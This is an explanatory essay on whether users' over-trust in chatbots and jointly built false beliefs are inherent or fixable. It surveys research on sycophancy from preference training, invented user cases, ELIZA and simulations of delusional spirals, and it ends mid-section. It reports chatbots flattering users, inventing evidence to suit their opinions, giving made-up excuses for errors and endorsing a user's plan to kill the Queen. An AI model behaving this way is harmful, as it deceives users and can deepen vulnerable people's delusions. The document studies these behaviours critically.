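# Whether Over-Trust in Conversational AI Is Inherent or Fixable

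## What over-trust and co-construction are, and what would make them inherent

Chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer messages in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, to write, to get advice and sometimes for company. Chatbots make mistakes, and users often trust them more than their track record warrants. In long conversations, a user and a chatbot can also develop a false belief together, leaving the user more certain of it than before. Researchers disagree about whether these problems are inherent in talking to a machine or result from how companies train, configure and sell current chatbots. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about words, since "inherent" and "fixable" each cover several different claims.

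In the first of two invented cases, a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out. The chatbot replies with a clear, friendly paragraph saying thirty days, and the exchange is over in a minute. She sends her letter without checking her lease, which requires sixty days, and loses a month's rent.

The other case takes three weeks. A retired surveyor tells a chatbot that the winning lottery numbers in his region seem to run higher around the full moon. The chatbot calls this intriguing and offers a way to tabulate it. He brings more draws, and the chatbot fits a formula to them and names it. When a draw goes against the formula, he proposes a correction for leap years, and the chatbot works it into the theory. By the third week he believes a theory that no single message contained. He thinks it is a law of nature, takes his brother's doubts for envy, and is spending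 his savings on tickets.

### The terms

Over-trust means believing a system is more reliable than it is on the matter at hand. Reliability has to be judged by subject, because a chatbot may deserve near-total trust on French grammar and very little on a lease it has never processed. Overreliance means acting on a system's output when the output is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), an overview of several decades of research, likewise distinguishes trust as a state of mind from overreliance as a behavior.

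Over-trust and over-reliance can each occur without the other. An accountant may believe that a chatbot is right 95% of the time when it is right 70% of the time, yet never act on an error because her firm makes her check every figure. A programmer who knows that the suggested code is often faulty may use it anyway to meet a deadline. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system, so people's behavior is only a rough guide to what they believe.

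Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability, and people can trust too much or too little. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) uses two older terms from automation research for these errors: misuse, relying on a system beyond its competence, and disuse, rejecting a system that would have helped. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work in which some users hesitated to accept predictions substantially more accurate than human ones, so making everyone warier would not solve the problem. On average, though, people seem to trust too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants mostly overestimated how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were to be correct. The models in that study are long out of date, so the size of the overestimate means little now.

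Sycophancy has a wide and a narrow definition. The wide one, used in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users to excess. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) need a narrower definition for their mathematics, so they count only agreement with a false view that the user's message states or implies. They class errors made when the user has signalled no view as failures of competence instead. The chatbot's wrong answer to the tenant was an error of this kind, because she had no opinion for it to agree with. Sycophancy can also occur without over-trust, as when a user reads that his question is brilliant and discounts the praise as he would a shop assistant's compliments.

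Co-construction is the joint building of a belief or story over many turns, with each side extending what the other has said. It can happen between people, and the belief can be true. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives the example of a long-married couple who recall an event together, each adding detail, until they have a memory that neither had alone. If both started from the same false memory, they come away more confident of it. Co-construction can also happen without flattery, since a chatbot could dispute every detail of the surveyor's leap-year correction without challenging the underlying belief about the moon. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. If the belief becomes fixed, so that contrary evidence no longer changes it, it is an AI-associated delusion. Many spirals presumably end before that, for example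 when a brother shows the user a spreadsheet that contradicts the belief.

The word "co-construction" implies that the chatbot contributes something, which is disputed. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) split the process into four paths of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones. They set out to test a rival account that has no path from chatbot to user. People have long incorporated radio and television into their delusions, and on this account the surveyor would have arrived at his law even if he had used a notebook instead of a chatbot.

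### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose a system is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a user accepts 90 of its answers. She rejects only ten. There are 30 wrong answers, so even if every rejection lands on a wrong one, she accepts at least 20 errors. She may accept more:

| How she picks the ten she rejects | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Only wrong answers | 70 | 20 |
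| At random | 63 | 27 |
| Only right answers | 60 | 30 |

Three users can each accept 90% of a system's answers and still differ in how well they detect errors. One rejects only wrong answers but misses some, another rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the third rejects right answers more often than wrong ones. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. Even those figures can mislead, because a user who already knew the answer will agree with a correct system without relying on it. Some experimenters therefore ask for the user's own answer before showing the system's, and count how often people switch. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) objects that counting outcomes cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

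Knowing the system's average accuracy does not tell users which answers to doubt, either. If a user correctly believes that the system is right 70% of the time, and so accepts 70 out of 100 answers at random, he will on average accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and reject 21 right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for models' own confidence scores, using "calibration" for knowing the average error rate and "discrimination" for knowing which particular answers are errors.

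Users who cannot check an answer are likely to judge it by how confident it sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on confidently phrased answers about 65% of the time on average. The study defines overreliance risk as the rate of reliance on such answers multiplied by the rate at which a model is confidently wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the risk was 40%. This calculation assumes that people rely on confident errors as often as on confident answers in general, which is reasonable when they can judge an answer only by its wording but overstates the risk when they know the subject.

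These calculations don't fit the surveyor's case very well, because he had no list of a hundred answers and rejecting any single answer would not have saved him. Ibrahim and colleagues argue more generally that measures built for one-off advice fail in conversation, where influence also works through framing and through which ideas come up. A user can reject half of a chatbot's suggestions and still adopt its framing of the question.

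### How a chatbot is built

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes the layers added to this model. The first is preference training, which moves the model towards answers that human raters prefer. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its scores steer the training of the first. The company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see, and often filters for prohibited content. Many products also have a memory, which stores material from earlier conversations and feeds it back to the model.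 The interface includes a text box, a voice or typing effect, and a line of small print about errors. At every turn the model receives the conversation so far, the instructions and any stored material, so what the surveyor typed about the moon is part of the input to later replies.

The interaction configuration is the adjustable part of a conversational AI, including its memory, persona, tone and readiness to disagree. A company can change much of it without training a new model, so it matters whether over-trust comes from the configuration or from something harder to change.

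### Four senses of "inherent"

In the dialogue sense, over-trust is inherent if conversing with a machine is enough to produce it. Even a chatbot that was run by a charity and never flattered anyone would then produce it. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, come closest to this view. They hold that fluent first-person talk signals a partner where there is none. They call this conflict ontological dissonance and describe it as a "structural consequence" of the design. They consider the conflict unavoidable but deny that it inevitably leads to delusion, and they think most users resolve it by treating the chatbot as a tool.

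Osler gives a simpler reason for pessimism: a chatbot has access to the user's life only through what the user types. If a user asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, the reply assumes the vault exists, and checking public sources cannot confirm whether it does. This is a good argument against relying on fact-checking as a fix, but it is less clear that the problem is specific to machines. A stranger on a telephone helpline cannot see the vault either, but can ask how the caller knows about it. Nothing in Osler's argument rules out a chatbot that asks the same question.

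In the training sense, the cause is the training method. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens and derive a correction to the reward that would prevent it. Their result supports both camps, because the tendency is inherent in preference training as developers commonly run it, when raters lean towards agreement, but a different reward would prevent the amplification. Errors unrelated to agreement, like the tenant's, would remain.

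In the psychological sense, over-trust comes from how people judge anything that speaks well. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) distinguish psychological trust from trustworthiness. Psychological trust is a user's willingness to depend on the system, which they trace to fluency, human-like cues, consistent and prompt replies, and ease of use. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, which they judge by the European Commission's seven requirements, including robustness, transparency and accountability. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, publishing a chatbot's error rates would make it more trustworthy by that list but might well make users trust it less. The essay draws on earlier studies and contains no measurements of its own, and it calls for research into how wide the gap between trust and trustworthiness is.

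Dohnány and colleagues think human psychology is only half of the explanation for over-trust. In their account, human habits, such as favouring information that fits existing beliefs, and the chatbot's tendency to validate users reinforce each other. If psychology were the whole explanation, people would over-trust a confident human adviser or a well-printed leaflet just as much, and chatbots would deserve no special blame. Dohnány and colleagues also point out that the raters in preference training have the same habits as users, so these habits affect both the model, through its training data, and the conversation, through the user.

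In the incentive sense, the problem is inherent because companies will not let engineers remove it, even though engineers could. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describes "perverse incentives" to train for more sycophancy. Gulati and Oliver compare the chatbot to a skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying organisation sets. This is the weakest of the four claims that the problem is inherent, because incentives differ between buyers and change with the law. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its nurses, for example, has no use for one that keeps them chatting.

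### Three senses of "fixable"

The most demanding sense of "fixable" is removal, meaning that no over-trust is left after the repair. No human adviser meets that standard, and a critic who shows that some over-trust survives every repair has refuted only the claim that over-trust is fixable in this sense.

A fairer standard is to reduce over-trust to the level people show with human advisers or static text. The comparison is feasible because psychologists were measuring how far people move towards another person's advice long before chatbots existed. If the tenant would have believed a letting agent or a leaflet that gave the same thirty-day figure, the chatbot did not make her more credulous. The choice of comparison matters much more for the surveyor, because a leaflet cannot extend his theory and a friend would soon lose interest in it. Over-trust could therefore be at the human level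 for single answers and far above it for conversations that run for weeks.

The remaining sense requires reducing overreliance without losing usefulness. A chatbot that refuses every question produces no overreliance, but it is useless. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* quantifies this trade-off for models that withhold the answers they score as uncertain. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would then give fewer than 38 of its 75 right answers and about two wrong ones, and leave some 60 questions unanswered. The loss is this large because the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In realistic factual tests, a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one 70 to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Better confidence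 scores would reduce the loss, so it reflects the current state of the technique more than a fixed limit.

Positions that sound opposed can be compatible if they use "inherent" in different senses. One can hold that preference training pushes models towards agreement, that a corrected reward would stop the push, that some companies will not make the correction, and that the tenant would believe the thirty days regardless. Dohnány and colleagues call a chatbot's companion-like behaviour "to some extent, a design choice", and on the same page report the opinion that users of sufficiently capable chatbots will almost inevitably relate to them as companions. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes into model, system and user, and propose measures for each, from better expressions of uncertainty to an extra click before an important decision. They do not promise that these measures would remove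 the problem.

They also reject the idea that progress will solve the problem, because errors in a more capable system are harder to notice. The earlier arithmetic partly supports them. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and its user accepts every answer, she accepts one error where she used to accept 20 or more. That is a large improvement, and her belief in the system is nearly accurate, but she now catches none of its mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the question it got wrong was about.

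The two camps disagree mainly about the size of the residual effect, the over-trust that remains after the best available changes to model, interface and user guidance. Those who blame settings and product choices expect it to be small, or no larger than with a human adviser. Those who blame dialogue itself expect it to be substantial, and they should also expect it to be larger in conversation than when people read the same words on a printed page.

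## The philosophical case that the problem lies in dialogue with a machine

Brosnahan and Lipińska give the fullest argument that dialogue itself is the problem. They try to explain why some people come to treat a chatbot as a someone, and why telling them it isn't one so often fails. Their argument is philosophical and has no data behind it, and the conversations they print are illustrations.

### From fluent talk to a hidden partner

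Brosnahan and Lipińska start from ordinary conversation, where anything that replies coherently, keeps to the point and uses phrases such as "I think" is nearly always a person. People therefore infer a mind from these cues without noticing. Chatbots produce the same cues, so some researchers would forbid them to say things like "I care" or "I am sad". Brosnahan and Lipińska think the problem goes deeper than emotional vocabulary, because "in my opinion" already implies somebody who holds the opinion.

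They then assume, without arguing for it, that the user is talking to nobody. Their example of the gap involves no emotion. A user asks a chatbot for a number's SHA-256 hash (a fixed-length code that a standard procedure computes from any input) and gets a wrong one. When he asks why, the chatbot says it mixed the code up with another in its cache, and later that it was lazy. Brosnahan and Lipińska regard both explanations as made-up, human-sounding excuses for a very different kind of fault.

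So the user faces ontological dissonance, a conflict between a conversation that sounds as if it has a partner in it and the fact that nobody is there. On this account, most people can resolve the conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool because they have other support, such as friends and steady confidence in their own judgment. Someone who is isolated or badly in need of recognition has less support and more to lose by giving up the partner, and may instead decide that the partner exists but is hidden or held back.

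From then on, disclaimers become part of the story. In one of the sample conversations, a user says the chatbot seems to understand her better than anyone. The chatbot denies that it understands things as people do. She asks whether it is limited in what it may say, the chatbot confirms that it follows guidelines, and she concludes that it is restricted. The chatbot's replies are accurate, but they still give her more support for the belief that someone is trapped inside it.

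### The double bind

To explain why a user who has doubts might stay, Brosnahan and Lipińska borrow the idea of the double bind, which the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his colleagues described in 1956 in a theory of schizophrenia. For example, a parent asks a child for a hug while physically drawing back. The child cannot obey the words and respect the gesture at the same time, and walking away feels like losing the parent. Nor can he point out the contradiction without making things worse.

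Conversation with a chatbot encourages users to confide in it, but they know that nobody is listening, which makes confiding pointless. Leaving is hard for an attached user because closing the window feels like abandoning someone. Saying this to the chatbot doesn't help either, because it warmly and attentively agrees that it has no feelings, and the conversation continues.

One weakness of this comparison is that a child depends on the parent from birth, whereas a user can easily leave until he becomes attached. The double bind may explain why an attached user stays, but the attachment needs another explanation, such as loneliness or flattery.

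Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that this situation can produce a "folie à deux technologique". The nineteenth-century psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret used *folie à deux*, madness of two, for a delusion that two people in a close, isolated relationship come to share. In the technological version, the user supplies the belief and the feeling, and the chatbot supplies confirmation and a continuing story. They think that even a chatbot that objects changes little, because it risks nothing by objecting. A friend who disagrees may quarrel or stay away, so the user takes the disagreement as coming from a person, while a chatbot's refusal comes across as procedure.

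Nielsen and Osler's *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes the version of the analogy proposed by Dohnány and colleagues, who also simulated such a loop. In the classical diagnosis, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic. Treating the chatbot as the source attributes psychosis to software, and treating the user as the recipient understates how ill some of these users are. The objection about software does not apply to Brosnahan and Lipińska, who say outright that the chatbot believes nothing. But their version then includes only one person with a delusion, so it has little in common with the classical diagnosis beyond isolation and steady confirmation.

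Brosnahan and Lipińska also claim less than their vocabulary might suggest. They deny that chatbots are a primary cause of mental illness, and they describe users who enjoy the fluency while keeping in mind that nobody is there. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but caution that the figure doesn't show whether the signs came before the chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots can induce psychosis by themselves, because with so many users, clinicians should then be seeing far more cases. That is a fair objection to a strong causal claim, but Brosnahan and Lipińska claim only that the conflict is built in and that the harm depends on the user.

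### Hallucinating with a machine

Osler reaches a related conclusion without assuming that users are confused about what they are talking to. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that a person's thinking can extend over tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998. Otto keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory, so Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory.

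Osler gives Otto a chatbot in place of the notebook. Its list of his favourite places includes the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which does not exist, and he wanders round Manhattan looking for a museum he "remembers". On Osler's view, Otto's remembering has itself gone wrong, because the chatbot was part of it, whereas on the usual view the chatbot has given him false information. How far a tool becomes part of someone's thinking depends, among other things, on how easily he can reach it, how personal it is and how much he trusts it. A tool therefore becomes part of a person's memory partly because he has stopped checking it, and a calibrated user would also stop checking a good notebook.

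In her other case, which is real, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen. He had first discussed the plan with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, which told him the plan was wise. Here the false beliefs were his own. Osler argues that the chatbot had a dual function. It held and developed his plans, as a journal might, and it also gave him confirmation that a journal cannot. People often rely on others for such confirmation. Osler, who has tinnitus, asks her partner whether he can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot can provide the same feeling of a shared world even to someone who would say it is only a program.

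Osler speculates that this confirmation helped turn Chail's belief into action, since psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often do not act on them. A single case cannot establish that, but her account does show that the chatbot, unlike the notebook, answers and agrees with the user. This difference is less mysterious than a missing subject, and the agreement, at least, looks adjustable.

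### ELIZA

If dialogue is enough to mislead people, it should have done so before preference training existed. ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum (1966) wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can be used to test this. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words by a fixed rule, without using human ratings. One rule would turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it worked the same way with any words after "I am". A script called DOCTOR made the replies resemble those of a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

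In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum reported that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy lasted even after he explained how the program worked. In 1976 he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024).

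These reports show that people can feel understood by a program that is neither a language model nor trained on approval. They are much weaker evidence about over-trust. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a personal problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave the role. The secretary's request could also be explained by her not wanting her employer to read something private over her shoulder. The Eliza Archaeology project has been unable to identify her, and it found that Weizenbaum's most famous sample dialogue exists in several versions and was tidied up before publication. Most importantly, ELIZA gave out no information, so users had nothing to believe on its authority.

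ELIZA also reflected design choices, including a familiar product decision. Weizenbaum says that one of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant hiding its own misunderstandings.

Weizenbaum's most useful observation is that a user may explain away an odd reply by crediting the partner with some deeper purpose, so that a blunder improves the partner's image. This is close to what Brosnahan and Lipińska say about disclaimers. But Weizenbaum adds that a user will not defend the illusion "against all odds", and that the image may collapse when it needs too many excuses. ELIZA made many obvious blunders. A modern chatbot makes far fewer, so its users have fewer chances to be disillusioned by accident.

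### The dials of belief

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct alternative. It treats a chatbot's output as testimony, meaning information that reaches the user through an apparently social agent. How far the testimony moves a belief depends on its precision, which is the weight the user gives it relative to what he already thinks. Suppose the surveyor from earlier puts the chance that his theory is right at 20%, and the chatbot's replies suggest 80%. If he takes a weighted average and gives his own view three times the weight, he ends at 35%. If he weighs them equally, he ends at 50%.

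Morrin and colleagues propose that the settings of an interaction, which they call dials, change this weight. Memory lets a chatbot bring back earlier themes, which makes it seem reliable and the story seem continuous. A warm persona raises the weight, while measured disagreement can make the user's entrenched beliefs easier to revise. Quick replies lengthen sessions and leave less time to ask anyone else. Morrin and colleagues expect persona and conversational style to matter more than low-level settings such as temperature, which controls how predictable the choice of words is. They don't treat sycophancy as a separate dial because they think it emerges from training, persona and memory together.

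Morrin and colleagues compare these effects to pharmacology, which yields falsifiable predictions. A warm chatbot with a long memory should convince people faster if they take medication that raises dopamine activity, as some Parkinson's drugs do, and more slowly if they take antipsychotics that block dopamine. Morrin and colleagues label the effects in their table of settings as hypotheses, so for now their account is no better tested than Brosnahan and Lipińska's, but it is easier to test because an experimenter can change one setting at a time.

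The two accounts also concern different beliefs. Ontological dissonance concerns what the user thinks the chatbot is, while over-trust concerns how reliable the user thinks it is. The tenant who believed the chatbot about her notice period could have sent her letter even if she had been certain that nobody was there. Morrin and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto and colleagues in which people's tendency to take a chatbot's advice was more closely associated with seeing it as intelligent than with seeing it as conscious. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that much of users' over-trust would remain even if they stopped believing in a hidden partner.

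Morrin and colleagues' account has a gap too. They define testimony as coming from an apparently social agent, which is very close to Brosnahan and Lipińska's opening claim. The dials Morrin and colleagues describe regulate how warm, continuous or quick the agent seems, but none of them removes the agent. If an effect remained with every dial at its safest setting, it would be compatible with both accounts.

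### Dialogue as a design choice

Other authors would say a company can change whether its AI appears to be an agent. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) call both emotional fluency and the chat format design choices. OpenAI chose that format for ChatGPT in 2022 and, according to *The Limits of Computation*, has not fully explained why. Bhat and Long contrast the chat format with TextFX, a Google writing tool that offers separate functions, such as generating metaphors, without simulating a conversation.

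In early 2025, Bhat gave six chatbots the same ten prompts and noted the features that suggest a caring person: affirming language, personal names, remarks about what the chatbot remembers, and text that appears as if someone were typing it. The audit covered what companies had built and did not measure what users believed as a result. Bhat and Long also overstate the complaint about typing. They say that the full answer usually exists almost at once, but language models produce text piece by piece, and gradual display often just shows the text as it arrives.

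Bhat and Long propose to "design for disillusionment" by replacing names like Claude with "Language Model Assistant", letting users switch off the typing effect, and adding periodic reminders that the system has no feelings. Brosnahan and Lipińska would expect the reminders to fail and the changes to the name and typing effect to work better. One of the proposed reminders begins with "I", the cue that is supposed to cause the problem.

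Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, want interfaces to mark which statements are uncertain and to end a conversation when everything has been said. Their explanation of over-trust is simpler than ontological dissonance. Eloquent people are usually knowledgeable, so listeners reasonably treat eloquence as a sign of knowledge, but this misleads them when they talk to chatbots. Diefenbach and Ullrich blame the combination of design and human psychology, so they would presumably not expect a new interface to remove the whole effect.

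### Four hard cases

Brosnahan and Lipińska's argument combines several properties that chatbots happen to have together. Cases that separate them help to show which one matters.

| Case | Sounds like someone | Someone is there | Responds to what the user says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that never says "I" | Less so | No | Yes |
| Search box giving the same text | Less so | No | One query at a time |
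| Engrossing novel | Yes | An author, but no narrator | No |
| Human pen friend | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly |

If first-person grammar is what signals a subject, a chatbot that never says "I" should cause much less trouble. Yet the surveyor's conversations would hardly change if every "I find this intriguing" became "this is intriguing", and most of ELIZA's lines were questions about "you". Brosnahan and Lipińska can answer that coherence and responsiveness are also cues, and they do list them. But then they need to say how much each cue contributes, or else removing any one of them could not refute the theory.

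If the tenant had typed her question into a search box and read the same clear paragraph, she would probably have believed it just as readily, for the reason Diefenbach and Ullrich give. Dialogue adds little to a mistake like hers. The surveyor's case is different, because a search box that treated each query as new could not have worked his leap-year correction into a theory from the week before. A search box that kept track of his queries and built on them could have, but it would then be a chatbot with a different layout.

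A first-person novel suggests the presence of a subject as strongly as any text can, though its narrator does not exist. Readers weep over such narrators but do not go looking for them. Nielsen and Osler similarly note that nobody calls viewers ill for mourning a film character. So a conflict between apparent presence and real absence is not enough to cause trouble and may not even be uncomfortable. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew she was typing to a program, may have felt no more torn than a reader does. Brosnahan and Lipińska could point out that a novel has an author and a cover that marks it as fiction. The more important difference seems to be that a novel never replies to its reader.

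The pen friend is the hardest case for their argument. They argue that text engages an abstract, analytical style of attention, which they associate with the brain's left hemisphere, and leaves out the gestures and shared surroundings that keep people in touch with reality. But this also applies to letters between people. If the surveyor's pen friend had praised his theory every day for three weeks, having a real person at the other end would not have protected him. Lasègue and Falret's patients were all human, so a delusion can grow between two people even when neither is a machine. Human correspondents are safer mainly because few of them would keep up the praise, since they get bored, have opinions of their own, and take days to answer.

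Together, the cases suggest that the danger comes from sustained, agreeable responsiveness rather than from the absence of a subject. Nielsen and Osler's theory faces the same difficulty. They describe an "existential drift", in which a user's whole sense of what is real shifts towards a private world, and attribute it to the chatbot's lack of a perspective of its own, which they say leaves it unable to offer the resistance that other people do. But a program without a perspective can still print an objection. Whether users would take that objection seriously is a separate, empirical question.

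### Whether "structural" means "unfixable"

Brosnahan and Lipińska propose reducing the problem by interrupting conversations, limiting how long they keep their continuity, and adding friction that makes users see the chatbot as an artefact again. They also cite Lipińska's principle of ontological adequacy, under which a chatbot must not simulate capacities it does not have. In *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025) also argue that the social context of conversation leads users to assign chatbots unjustified social roles, and they too recommend friction. For all these authors, "structural" means that the problem follows from the product's present form and that changing this form could reduce it.

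A chatbot that kept strictly to ontological adequacy might have no persona and express no concern, so people who find comfort in these would lose it. But someone who only wants help with a tax return would lose very little. Brosnahan and Lipińska doubt that companies will make such changes on a large scale unless somebody compels them, so their practical pessimism is based more on incentives than on ontology.

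### What could be checked

The claim that disclaimers fail is the easiest to test, and experimenters have already begun to vary disclaimers and human-like presentation. A full test would run for weeks and randomly assign users to an ordinary chatbot, the same chatbot with repeated disclaimers, or a chatbot without a persona, first-person language or disclaimers. Brosnahan and Lipińska should predict that belief in a hidden partner falls in the third group and hardly changes in the second. They also say that disclaimers lose their effect with repetition, so any early benefit should fade.

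As it stands, the theory can explain both a user who accepts a disclaimer (she had other support) and a user who treats it as evidence of a mind trapped in the chatbot (she did not). To test the theory, researchers would have to measure isolation and emotional need beforehand and predict how each user will respond. They should also distinguish disclaimers that the chatbot is not conscious from disclaimers that it makes mistakes, because whether it is conscious is a separate question from whether its lottery formula works.

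Researchers could test the claim that a machine's objections carry no weight because the machine has nothing at stake by showing people the same objection under a human's name and under a chatbot's. Some evidence already counts against the general claim. Morrin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and did so better than a single fact-check. However, those participants had not built their theories with the chatbot and had no attachment to it that an argument could threaten.

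## Mathematical models of a user talking to an agreeable chatbot

If sustained agreement is what makes long conversations dangerous, it should be able to produce a delusional spiral even in a user who is neither lonely nor prone to wishful thinking. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she changes her confidence by exactly as much as the rules of probability prescribe, given what she assumes about the chatbot.

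### One round of conversation

The conversation is about a single yes-or-no fact, H. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The truth is always H = 1, and the user starts out giving each possibility a 50% probability.

Each round has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random in proportion to her confidence, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe voices that opinion 70% of the time. Second, the chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest thinking of them as the day's headlines, one about whether a study found a link between vaccines and autism, and one about whether a child had a sore arm or a severe allergic reaction after a flu shot. Each headline has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. Third, the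 chatbot tells the user about one of the headlines. Fourth, she updates her confidence, and a new round begins with new headlines.

The chatbot chooses each reply by one of two rules. Under the impartial rule, it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic rule, it sends whichever headline, real or invented, will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply follows the sycophantic rule. If she changes sides in the next round, a sycophantic reply will support her new opinion; the chatbot has no goal of turning her against vaccines.

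A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs when the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

### The naive user

The first user tested assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, so she treats every message as a real headline. Each message should multiply her odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) in favor of whichever claim it supports. If she starts from even odds, she spirals, reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood (odds of 99 to 1), when messages for the falsehood outnumber those for the truth by twelve. A lead of eleven takes her to about 86 to 1, and a lead of twelve to about 130 to 1.

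With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), this is rare. Since 60% of the messages point to the truth, the chance that misleading messages ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. Chandra and colleagues accordingly found a rate just above zero, because long runs of misleading messages occasionally occur by chance.

At π = 1 the rate is one half. Every message repeats the user's opinion back to her as news, so she learns nothing about vaccines and becomes certain of one side or the other with equal probability. Chandra and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the opinion she first expressed. This is slightly too strong, because under their rules she ends up certain of the side she first expressed only about 74% of the time. She can still change sides in the early rounds, while her confidence is low.

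The spiral rate rises between these extremes and is already significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. At π = 0.5, the rules imply that about 31% of naive users will eventually cross the threshold. The model also has a tipping point at π = 1/6, which the paper does not discuss. If a user is already almost sure of the falsehood and voices it nearly every time, all the sycophantic replies and 40% of the impartial ones support her. When π is above 1/6, most replies therefore support the falsehood, and her belief in it sustains itself. Below that rate, even a badly misled user tends to drift back toward the truth.

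*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) starts from a similar model. The user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional, and the user's love of flattery is one of the parameters.

To separate flattery from plain error, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It causes spirals too, because a naive user treats the random headlines as evidence. If every reply is random, her confidence moves like the score in a coin-tossing game and would reach the threshold at some point in about 23% of 100-round conversations. The sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more spirals at every π above zero. Its flattery follows the user's opinion as it shifts, whereas random inventions can push her in either direction.

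### A chatbot that only tells the truth

One popular remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up, for example by having them look up sources and cite them. Chandra and colleagues represent this with a "factual" sycophant, which may report only real headlines but still chooses the one that suits the user better. Its effect is easiest to see in how often its replies agree with her:

| Chatbot's rule for the reply | Agrees when she voices the falsehood | Agrees when she voices the truth |
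|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| Sycophantic, true headlines only | 64% | 84% |
| Sycophantic, may invent | 100% | 100% |

The factual sycophant has two headlines to choose from, so it has to contradict the user only when both go against her. This happens 36% of the time when she voices the falsehood. Being limited to true headlines therefore reduces the flattery but doesn't eliminate it. In the simulations, the factual sycophant caused fewer spirals than the inventing one, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1. If the chatbot always selected headlines this way, the paper's settings imply that about 15% of naive users would end up certain of the falsehood, given enough rounds.

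The figure depends on how much choice the chatbot has. A chatbot with twenty headlines would almost always find one that suited the user, and would then be nearly as misleading as one that makes facts up. The simulation probably overstates how well this remedy works, because real chatbots have far more than two facts to choose from on most subjects.

### A user who has been warned

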